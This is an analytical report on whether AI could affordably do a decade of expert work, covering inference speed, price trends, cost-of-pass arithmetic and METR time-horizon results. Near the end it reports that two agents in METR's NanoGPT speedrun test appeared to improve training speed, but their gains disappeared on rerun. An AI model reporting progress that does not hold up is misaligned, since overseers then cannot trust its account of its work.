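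Erdil also finds that speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would run at about a tenth of the speed. Three generations of Nvidia chips each added about 25% to speed at a fixed cost per token. At that rate, making up for the tenfold slowdown would take about ten generations. If expert-level thinking needs much larger models, those models may run more slowly than today's.

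Specialised chips change the hardware limits. Cerebras makes each of its chips from a whole wafer, the disc of silicon normally cut into many chips. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) explains that the wafer holds 44 gigabytes of memory next to the circuits that do the arithmetic, so parameters never have to come in from separate memory chips. Cerebras blames slow memory for ordinary chips' speed limits. Erdil puts more weight on delays in messages between chips, and notes that Groq's chips can read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100 but in 2024 served models only two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based provider. A wafer probably helps with both problems, since messages within it travel only short distances.

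### What providers charge for speed

If providers charged in proportion to chip time and Steinhardt's rule held, price would rise in proportion to the square root of speed, but actual premiums have mostly been higher.

| Offer | Speed gain | Price multiple | Multiple under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.5 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.8, May 2026 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
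| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI Ultrafast | up to 14 | 3, rising to 6 | 3.7 |

The Anthropic figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* and VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is here with 3x cheaper fast mode*. Anthropic cut the price of fast mode from six times the standard price to two within four months without changing the speed gain, so the technology can't have required the six-fold price. The Codex figures come from OpenAI's *Speed* and are for credits in its coding tool. OpenAI's *Fast mode* gives the price of the faster GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises large customers more than 80 tokens a second from it, which is more cautious than 2.5 times the standard speed.

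In the Ultrafast row, OpenAI measured the 14-fold speed gain on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the price multiples are for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate through February 2027 and six times from March. The threefold price is about what the rule would give, although the rule is for splitting work over a larger number of ordinary chips and this service uses different chips.

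At six times the standard rates for writing, re-reading and storing text, the agent's decade from the previous section would cost about $592,000 on GPT-6 Astra and $82,000 on GPT-6.1 Sol. Both amounts are more than the price of a typical car but far less than the expert's $2.4 million.

### Many copies and one fast thinker

How much time a buyer saves by running more copies, rather than faster ones, depends on the longest chain of steps that each need the result of the one before. Suppose this chain makes up a quarter of the decade's work, or 5,000 hours of thinking. That comes to about 152 million tokens, which one copy writes in 35 days at 50 tokens a second and in just over two days at 750. A million copies at 50 tokens a second would still need 35 days.

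Copies can help a little within the chain by trying different approaches to the same step. If a proof has 100 steps, and one attempt at a step takes a day and succeeds one time in ten, a single copy needs about 1,000 days. Ten copies working on the same step have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds on a given day, so they finish in about 154 days. A hundred copies finish in 100 days but use ten times as much computing as the single copy. Adding more copies saves no more time, because each step still takes a day. If the model thought ten times faster, the hundred copies would finish in ten days.

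This also assumes that the copies' attempts differ. A hundred copies of one model may try the same few ideas, in which case using ten times as many copies would raise the chance of success much less than tenfold.

### The part of the work that isn't thinking

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share allows. If thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

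1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose that a decade-long project takes 20,000 hours, with 60% spent thinking and 40% spent waiting for experiments. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the 12,000 hours of thinking to 120 but leaves the 8,000 hours of waiting, so the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. Working around the clock, it takes 338 days instead of 833. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which cuts the project to 383 days. Infinitely fast thinking would cut it to 333.

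| Share of the project that is thinking | Time at 10 times human speed | Time at 100 times | Time if thinking were instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 383 days | 338 days | 333 days |
| 90% | 158 days | 91 days | 83 days |
| 99% | 91 days | 17 days | 8 days |

At 100 times human speed, a ten-year project could finish in two weeks only if it included no more than about 140 hours of waiting.

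Defenders of the claim can answer that the 40% isn't fixed. A faster thinker could plan better experiments, drop the useless ones and run several at once. If it halved the waiting, the project would take 172 days, which would save more time than any further increase in thinking speed. How much waiting it could cut depends on whether each experiment needs the previous one's result, the same limit that applies to copies.

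Good measurements of waiting in real agent runs are scarce. The most useful one comes from Cerebras, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its standard and Ultrafast modes on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks such as legal briefs and financial models. Ultrafast mode generated tokens up to 14 times faster but finished the tasks only 5.6 times faster. If the full 14-fold gain applied throughout, Amdahl's formula implies that about 12% of the original time went on something other than generating tokens, and that even instant generation would speed these tasks up less than ninefold. Cerebras sells the chips and ran the test itself, so it had no reason to understate the speed-up.

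Research tasks seem to involve much more waiting. In METR's eight-hour runs on machine-learning research, agents wrote about 499,000 tokens each. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, writing would take under three hours, leaving more than five for reading input, running programs and training models. Instant writing would therefore shorten the runs by only roughly a third.

Delays also add up between an agent's steps. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* points out that each call to the model waits for the previous one to finish. The agent in the previous section made 606,000 calls. A one-second delay on each adds seven days, as long as it takes to write the whole decade of thinking at 1,000 tokens a second. A ten-second software test on each call would add another 70 days. Fast modes don't remove these delays. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation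 says the mode increases tokens per second but doesn't shorten the wait for the first token. Even the quickest model in the July Artificial Analysis comparison, a small one from Google, took 0.35 seconds to start answering, which adds up to two and a half days over 606,000 calls.

### When speed is worth paying for

Faster output is worth paying for when an expert is waiting for the answer. Suppose an agent running on Opus 4.8 makes 20 calls, writing 1,000 tokens and re-reading a 100,000-token context in each. Going from 50 to 125 tokens a second saves four minutes, which is worth $8 if the expert is paid $120 an hour. Fast mode adds about $1.50 to the bill.

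Erdil found that 2024 prices made most sense if buyers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed, so doubling the speed made it worth eight times as much. That can't be true of all work, because OpenAI also sells GPT-6 Astra at half price to customers who accept slower processing. A firm with 20,000 separate tax questions would lose little by taking the discount and running many copies. When Anthropic launched its fast mode, it recommended fast mode for live debugging and standard mode for long unattended runs.

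That advice fits runs with no deadline, but it fits less well when the run is one long chain of reasoning that somebody needs soon. Mathematics and software with quick automatic tests are the best candidates for paying more for speed, since they combine long chains with little waiting. OpenAI's own list mostly covers urgent cases, such as system failures, suspicious transactions and customers on the phone. It also includes research. OpenAI's staff used to start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning, and they now expect to fit several rounds into a working day. That should work when the experiments consist mostly of running the model. In a laboratory where cells take three weeks to grow, getting the next plan in one minute instead of 14 makes almost no difference.

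## Price records: cheaper tokens, dearer frontier tasks

Most of the bills so far use list prices from a single month, November 2026. People who expect AI to take over expert work often add that prices are collapsing, and people who doubt it reply that their AI bills keep going up. Both can be right, because they may be talking about different prices:

- the price per token;
- the price of a fixed level of performance, meaning what it costs to run the cheapest model that can reach a given test score;
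- the price of a completed task on the best model available at the time, usually called the frontier model.

### Tokens

The median list price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). Part of that fall comes from changes in the mix of models on sale. Input prices in the same dataset range from $0.01 per million tokens for Liquid's small models to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro, so a vendor can lower the median by adding small models without cutting any price. Prices at the top of the market fell much less, from $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 to $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

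A given model's price rarely changes after release. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, followed individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that their prices fell only about 7% a year. Zhu also built a hedonic index, which estimates how price varies with capability and adjusts for it. On that measure, the price per token fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). All of that fall came from vendors selling more capable models, not from lower prices for existing ones.

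The 40% figure is sensitive to how Zhu measures capability. The scale is based on benchmark scores, and six of its anchors (fixed reference points) may be contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the answers in training. Leaving out these anchors barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of Zhu's statistical treatments it reduced the yearly fall by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms, compared with a main estimate of 0.51.

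Vendors cut some list prices during 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had cut or frozen prices within six weeks. OpenAI's large cuts were for its smaller models, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. Anthropic charges $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, less than for Opus 5. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* cites Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs like Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

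The prices businesses pay have fallen faster than the price of any one model. Ramp, a platform that handles companies' spending, found that American firms paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September (Fortune, 2026). Frontier models' share of usage dropped from about 53% to 45% between early August and September, so some of the saving came from customers moving to cheaper models. The agent's decade of work on Claude Fable 5.2 costs $42,500, an average of $0.69 per million tokens including re-reading. If Ramp also counts re-read text, that is close to what businesses were paying in September.

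### A fixed level of performance

Epoch AI used data up to early 2025 to measure how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls. For each of six benchmarks, it chose a score and kept each model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model had. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time.

Epoch tracks prices on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 scored 33% on it in March 2023 at an average of $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024 a small model, Phi 4, scored 53% at $0.12. Those two prices work out to a 27-fold fall each year, while Epoch's fitted line gives about 40-fold.

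Across all the benchmarks and scores, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. When Epoch dropped the data from before 2024, the median rose to 200-fold. Stanford's AI Index reports a slower fall, in a widely quoted figure that PYMNTS repeats. The price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 to $0.07 between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 20-fold a year.

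Epoch left out reasoning models, which write long workings before they answer, because their price per token understates what they cost to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, included them by pricing the whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the cheapest available token prices, for dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Their regression was

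log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × performance + β₂ × time,

so β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a model with the same score. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
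| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

A value below 1 means the price rose. The software benchmark is the closest of the three to paid expert work, but it has too little data to show that the price fell.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that prices fall 13-fold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who wrote the underlying report, also counted the tokens models use and looked at five benchmarks of mathematics, science and puzzles. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives one of their examples. OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at $0.0004 a question.

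Both groups found that prices fall fastest for high scores that models have only recently reached. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it and 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, those rates would cut the price about 75-fold and 5-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

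Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, tried to estimate the fall in cost rather than price. They combined yearly gains of about 1.5-fold from better hardware and about 3-fold from more efficient algorithms, and concluded that the cost of computing for a fixed job falls at least fourfold each year.

The last column below shows how long the cost of a job would take to fall 60-fold, from $2.4 million (the lower estimate of an expert's pay for a decade) to $40,000, if each rate continued.

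| Series | What it tracks | Yearly fall | Years to fall 60-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu, same model | List price per token | 1.07-fold | 58 |
| Zhu, hedonic | List price per token, adjusted for capability | 1.7-fold | 8 |
| Genewein and colleagues | Computing cost of a fixed job | 4-fold | 3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of a given benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Price of a given benchmark score | 13-fold | 1.6 |
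| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at a given score, without reasoning models | 50-fold | 1 |

The fastest-falling price series track what a buyer would pay by switching to the cheapest adequate model the moment it appears. Real customers don't do that, as Emberson and Roodman acknowledge, so they save less. Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would lower the price of a given test score more than the price of useful work. For planning, a 4-fold price drop each year seems a safer guess than 13-fold or 50-fold, and even that would close a 60-fold gap in three years. But that rate applies only to jobs that some model can already do.

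### A completed task at the frontier

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model scored highest on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. They give an example of how this can happen while inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs 10 times as much.

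The estimate rests on only five to seven frontier models per benchmark. In the larger samples, extra spending seems to matter more in some fields than others. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of the test constant cut the rate of improvement roughly in half. The effect was much smaller on the mathematics and software benchmarks, where most of the improvement didn't depend on spending more per test.

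Better models don't always cost more to use, either. *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (Artificial Analysis, July 2026) charted scores on Artificial Analysis' composite test against the cost per task. All three GPT-5.6 models improved on the best trade-offs that GPT-5.5 had offered. In Zhu's data, which end that month, the quality-adjusted price per completed task did not clearly fall. The price didn't necessarily rise, and buyers of different kinds of work may have seen opposite trends.

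### Paying for failed attempts

Frontier tasks are also expensive because models often fail at them. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, a Stanford-led paper, turned this into a formula:

cost of pass = cost of one attempt / probability that an attempt succeeds.

Suppose an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time. A correct result takes 1/0.2 = 5 attempts on average, so the cost of pass is $10. The chance that the first ten attempts all fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so roughly one buyer in nine will spend more than $20.

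Erol and colleagues then compare this with the cost of hiring an expert, whom they assume to be right almost every time, and take the cheaper of the two as the best price for that problem. If the problem takes a $120-an-hour expert one hour, a model at $2 an attempt is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than one time in 60. That low threshold is probably the best argument for using AI on hard problems when it mostly fails.

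Their dollar figures, for models released up to early 2025, average this best price over all the problems in a benchmark. With a human expert available, a problem from the 2024 AIME cost $2.03 on average using o3-mini and $14.01 using GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, the best model they tested was o1, with an average of $8.07. One attempt at a multiple-choice question costs a small fraction of that, so most of the $8.07 is probably the expert's fee on questions the model couldn't answer.

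They also tested ways of using more computing on each problem, such as having a model answer several times and taking the majority answer. The small gains in accuracy were rarely worth the extra cost. This makes it less likely that weaker models could do expert work simply by running for longer.

The formula leaves out several things that matter for expert work:

- **Checking.** Benchmarks come with an answer key, but a buyer has to find out which attempt was right. If each check takes a $120-an-hour expert 15 minutes, an attempt costs $32 instead of $2, and the cost of pass rises from $10 to $160. Doing the hour of work by hand would be cheaper. The model wins only if a check takes less than 11 minutes.
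- **Repeated failures.** The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A model with a 20% score on a benchmark might solve every problem one time in five, or it might solve a fifth of the problems every time and never solve the rest. In the second case, no number of retries helps with the other 80%. Erol and colleagues avoid this by estimating a success rate for each problem separately, but anyone who divides a price by a benchmark's average score will miss it.
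- **Mistakes and delay.** A wrong legal opinion that gets past the check can cost far more than the tokens. Retries also take time, which matters if each attempt is a week of work.

### Price and cost

Price records show what vendors charged, which can be well above or below their costs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate price from cost by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Many companies compete to host these models, so their prices should stay close to cost. On the mathematics benchmark, the price of a given score fell 4.7-fold a year among open-weight models and 11.7-fold among all models. The gap suggests that shrinking margins caused much of the faster fall among all models. On the science questions, the two rates were close, at 4.6-fold and 5.3-fold.

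Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a new level of performance can charge extra until rivals catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that falling prices needn't mean production costs are falling as fast. A margin can disappear only once, so the part of the price fall that comes from shrinking margins can't continue for long.

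Prices can also be too low to last. DSHR's Blog's *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) compares AI companies to drug dealers who give away the first dose and raise the price later. It quotes the writer Ethan Ding on start-ups that sell $20-a-month subscriptions at cost to grow. If that is typical, today's prices understate what a decade of work will cost once investors want a return. Ramp's figures show no such rise in what businesses paid per token up to September 2026, but they don't include what the tokens cost to produce.

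The largest cost is the chips and the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The largest known site, which is close to a gigawatt, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If a typical gigawatt site had the same capacity and its owner spread the building cost over five years, the cost would be:

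- $38 billion / 5 + $0.9 billion = $8.5 billion a year
- 1.5 million chips × 8,760 hours = 13.1 billion chip-hours a year
- $8.5 billion / 13.1 billion = about $0.65 per H100-hour

Financing at 10% would raise this to about $0.83. The estimates in earlier sections used rents of $2, $3 and $12 an hour for an H100. The difference includes idle time, staff, the higher cost per operation of older chips, and the owner's profit. The cost of writing a token is proportional to the rent, so the choice between $2 and $12 changes the cost of a decade of thinking more than a year of technical progress does at Genewein and colleagues' rate.

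Rent also depends on demand for chips. When demand exceeds supply, owners can charge whatever the keenest customers will pay, even if the chips cost no more to run. Epoch AI described demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply in November 2026. Better hardware has the opposite effect, but the gains have been uneven. Epoch's figures show computing power per dollar of chip spending growing 49% a year since 2023, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over.

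Vendors' total spending is rising quickly even as tokens get cheaper. By Epoch's count, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The cost of training frontier models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, and customers eventually have to cover it.

### Work that no model has finished

Every price series for a fixed level of performance starts on the day a model first reaches that level. Before then, the cost of pass is infinite because the success rate is zero. If no model can do the equivalent of a mathematician's ten years of work on one conjecture, price records can't show what that would cost. They can only suggest how the price might change after a model first does it.

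Suppose the first success costs $10 million. The price would have to fall 250-fold to match that of a car, which would take about four years at 4-fold a year and just over two at 13-fold. Genewein and colleagues do a similar calculation for a job that uses $1 billion of computing today. At 4-fold a year, it would cost about $250,000 in six years and $15,000 in eight. These projections use rates measured mostly on short test questions. A long project also involves re-reading, dead ends and experiments, and nobody has tracked the price of those for long enough to know whether it falls as fast.

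Falling prices also help some buyers much more than others. Clients ask a tax adviser similar questions every year, so once a model can answer them, the answers get cheaper each year. But a conjecture needs proving only once, so whoever pays for the first proof pays the frontier price, and a later model's ability to find the same proof for $1,000 is worth very little. The buyer can wait for cheaper models if the delay doesn't matter and those models will be able to solve the problem.

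## Benchmarks that track spending: do the hours add up?

Falling prices only help with work that some model can finish. The usual measure of how long a job AI can finish is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

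chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty by the time a person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

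### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, GPT-5's at 3.6 hours and Claude Opus 4.5's at 5.3 hours, with a range for Opus of 2.8 to 12 hours. METR's set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, and from May METR warned on its website that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

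*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's results from a new set of much longer, more open-ended tasks. Leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

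The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed grading AI by the length of the human tasks it can match. A one-year AI, for example, does as well as an expert who has a year for the job. Doing a decade of expert thinking would take a ten-year AI. METR's result is closer to a one-week AI, and only for the kinds of work in its tests.

A decade of work is 20,000 hours, 500 times as long as a 40-hour week, so going from a week to a decade takes about nine doublings. The doubling time in METR's January figures depends on the starting year, and the table shows how long nine doublings would take at each rate.

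| Trend | Doubling time | Time to get from a week to a decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 2.2 years |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 2.7 years |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 3.2 years |
| METR, models since 2019 | 196 days | 4.8 years |

Errors in measuring how long tasks take people don't affect these projections much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's calculation allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is a little over one doubling and would move the projected dates by four to eight months.

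A bigger problem is that multiplying the human time by the same factor may not always raise the difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's January tasks with 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes difficulty rises fairly steadily, but the tasks stop far short of a year. Timing a person on a ten-year task would take ten years, so METR could hardly check the last part of the trend the way it checked the first.

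### The person on the clock is a newcomer

METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, but they were new to each task. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

This matters a lot over a decade. By year eight, an expert knows which methods have failed, whose data to trust and which parts of the problem are connected. An AI with a one-week horizon is like a capable newcomer in the first week of a job. Five hundred newcomers who each worked for a week and left notes for the next would put in 20,000 hours, about as many as one person works in ten years, but few managers would expect them to achieve as much.

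METR also treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do it at once. A long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that only somebody who remembers the earlier fixes would understand. By this rule, the tax adviser's decade from the start of this report is a one-hour task done 20,000 times, while the mathematician's is a single task of 20,000 hours.

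METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people graded the work as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a view of messier work. It estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks at OpenAI on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
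| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the tasks took three and six hours on average, METR's curve fits these figures with a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. These estimates are rough because each month has only two data points. The October horizon is 17 times shorter than a working week. The increase since March implies a doubling every five months. At that rate, getting from the October horizon to 20,000 hours would take 13 doublings, or about five and a half years.

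In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing, at least for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Some of the slow growth in real work may be due to changes in the tasks. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

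### What an hour of work costs near a model's limit

METR reports the best a model can do and spends freely to find out. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord asked what that performance costs for each hour of human work it replaces. If attempting a task that takes a human two hours costs $26, the hourly cost is $13. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to calculate this, because METR often keeps spending long after a model has stopped improving.

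Ord used a METR chart that plots the length of task a model can manage against the money spent on each task. The line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The curves for models rise and then flatten. On each one Ord marked a "sweet spot", where the model costs least per hour of human work, and the start of the plateau, where spending 10% more increases the length of task the model can manage by only 1%.

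The last column below shows what 20,000 hours of short tasks would cost at each rate. It covers only short tasks because none of these models could do longer ones with much success.

| Model and type of task | Cost per hour of human work | 20,000 hours at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | $8,000 |
| Grok 4, start of plateau | $13 | $260,000 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $260,000 |
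| o3, sweet spot | $40 | $800,000 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | $2.4 million |
| o3, 90-minute tasks (its full horizon) | $350 | $7 million |
| Software engineer | $120 | $2.4 million |

At its full time horizon, the agent fails half the time. Including failed attempts raises o3's cost from $350 per hour of work to $700 per hour of work done correctly.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. He concluded that rising spending explains part of METR's trend, and that models will often be too expensive to use on the longest tasks they can do. He called the evidence moderate. It covers few models, and some of the curves turn up at the end because the models did not submit their answers until the last moment. He was also puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so expensive. METR had apparently estimated their prices from the prices of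 an older model, o1, so the true costs could be several times lower. If they were four times lower, o3 would cost less than the engineer even at its full horizon.

One reply to Ord is that longer jobs cost more whoever does them. Suppose one model costs $5 to do a job that takes a $120-an-hour expert one hour, and its successor costs $50 to do a ten-hour job. Spending has risen tenfold, but both models cost about 4% of what the expert would. Under this reply, the extra spending counts as buying performance only if the share of human cost rises, as it would if the successor needed $600 for the ten-hour job. On this view, a better model mostly extends the range of tasks it can do at a low share of human cost, and its costs climb steeply only beyond that range.

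Ord's hourly cost already divides by the length of the task, so the two sides agree on the arithmetic. They disagree about whether new models have made their gains at low shares of human cost or by spending closer to the human price. The reply illustrates its argument with made-up curves, and its claim that most of the 2025 gains came at low shares of human cost is a guess. Some later evidence supports it. A July 2026 METR note on ways to measure agents quotes a study by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by completing more tasks, more reliably, and not by using fewer tokens. That fits models extending their range, but it doesn't give a cost per hour.

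OpenAI's data give a rough estimate for 2026. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October. The Russian report puts agents' running time at 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an agent costs about $53 for each hour it runs, and 20,000 hours would cost about $1.05 million. The earlier token arithmetic gives $98,600 for a decade on GPT-6 Astra at the speed of human thought. An agent that writes six times faster would cost about $590,000 over 20,000 hours, which is within a factor of two of the estimate from OpenAI's data. The $1.05 million is less than half of the expert's pay, but it covers running time, and an agent can spend many hours on a task it then fails.

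### If failure is equally likely in every hour

Ord has also proposed a simple model of why long tasks are so much harder. An agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, halving after each stretch of a fixed length, which is the agent's half-life. For a task that takes t hours and an agent with a half-life of h hours,

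chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

The half-life equals the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 40-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task half the time and an 80-hour task a quarter of the time. Its chance of completing a task ten times as long as its horizon is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000.

Retrying until something works costs c × t × 2^(t/h), where c is the agent's cost per hour of human work. An expert paid w an hour costs w × t. The agent is therefore cheaper only when

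t < h × log₂(w/c).

With c at $5 (Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 on hour-long tasks is $1 to $10) and w at $120, an agent with a 40-hour horizon costs less than the expert on tasks of up to 183 hours, or about a month of work. Making its tokens ten times cheaper would extend that only to 316 hours, while doubling its horizon would extend it to 367. To cost less than the expert on a single 20,000-hour task, the agent would need a horizon of about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work. In this model, better reliability helps with long work far more than falling prices do.

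In the model, nobody checks the work until the end. If somebody can divide the decade into 500 separate weeks and check each week's result, a failure means redoing one week instead of the whole project. Each week takes two attempts on average at $200 each, so the agent's work costs $200,000. A two-hour expert check on every attempt adds $240,000. The total of $440,000 is less than a fifth of the expert's $2.4 million, while the same agent working unchecked would cost a practically infinite amount.

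METR's results suggest that many of the retries would be wasted. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the AI also failed every time on a third of the 500 weeks of work, an expert would have to do those 167 weeks, at a cost of about $800,000.

OpenAI's research tasks also contradict a constant failure rate, because agents do better on longer tasks than it predicts. If agents succeed on 46% of three-hour tasks, a constant failure rate predicts 0.46², or 21%, for six-hour tasks, but OpenAI estimated 35%. For March, it predicts 5% and OpenAI estimated 13%. Agents may be catching and fixing some of their own mistakes. Some tasks may also be too hard for them however short, while others are easy even when long.

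Splitting up a project depends on somebody knowing what the pieces are. A company moving 500 programs to a new system can list them in advance, but a mathematician doesn't know in year one what she will need to prove in year six, and finding that out is much of the work. She also can't judge most intermediate steps by whether they lead to a proof, since nobody knows yet.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

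The time horizon counts only passes and failures, and it doesn't specify how much an agent may spend. In July 2026 METR introduced the expenditure horizon, which addresses both limitations. It applies to problems with a continuous score, such as how fast a program runs. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent makes at least as much progress as people do with the same money. Below that budget, the agent makes more progress for the money.

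METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Contestants race to train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it predicts unseen text to a fixed standard. By April 2026, 82 records had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR chose the contest partly because results are easy to check, and because Muon, a training method that came out of it, has since spread widely in the field.

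METR first estimated what progress costs when people make it. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together took about 140 hours and improved speed by 9.8%. It also had a language model estimate the work behind every other record, and scaled those estimates up because the model had underestimated the six known cases. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

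METR then gave six AI models the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and asked each to improve it. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 on tokens and chip time over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their programs. The other four had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster. GPT-5.5 came second, with a speedup of about 1% and a horizon of $2,300.

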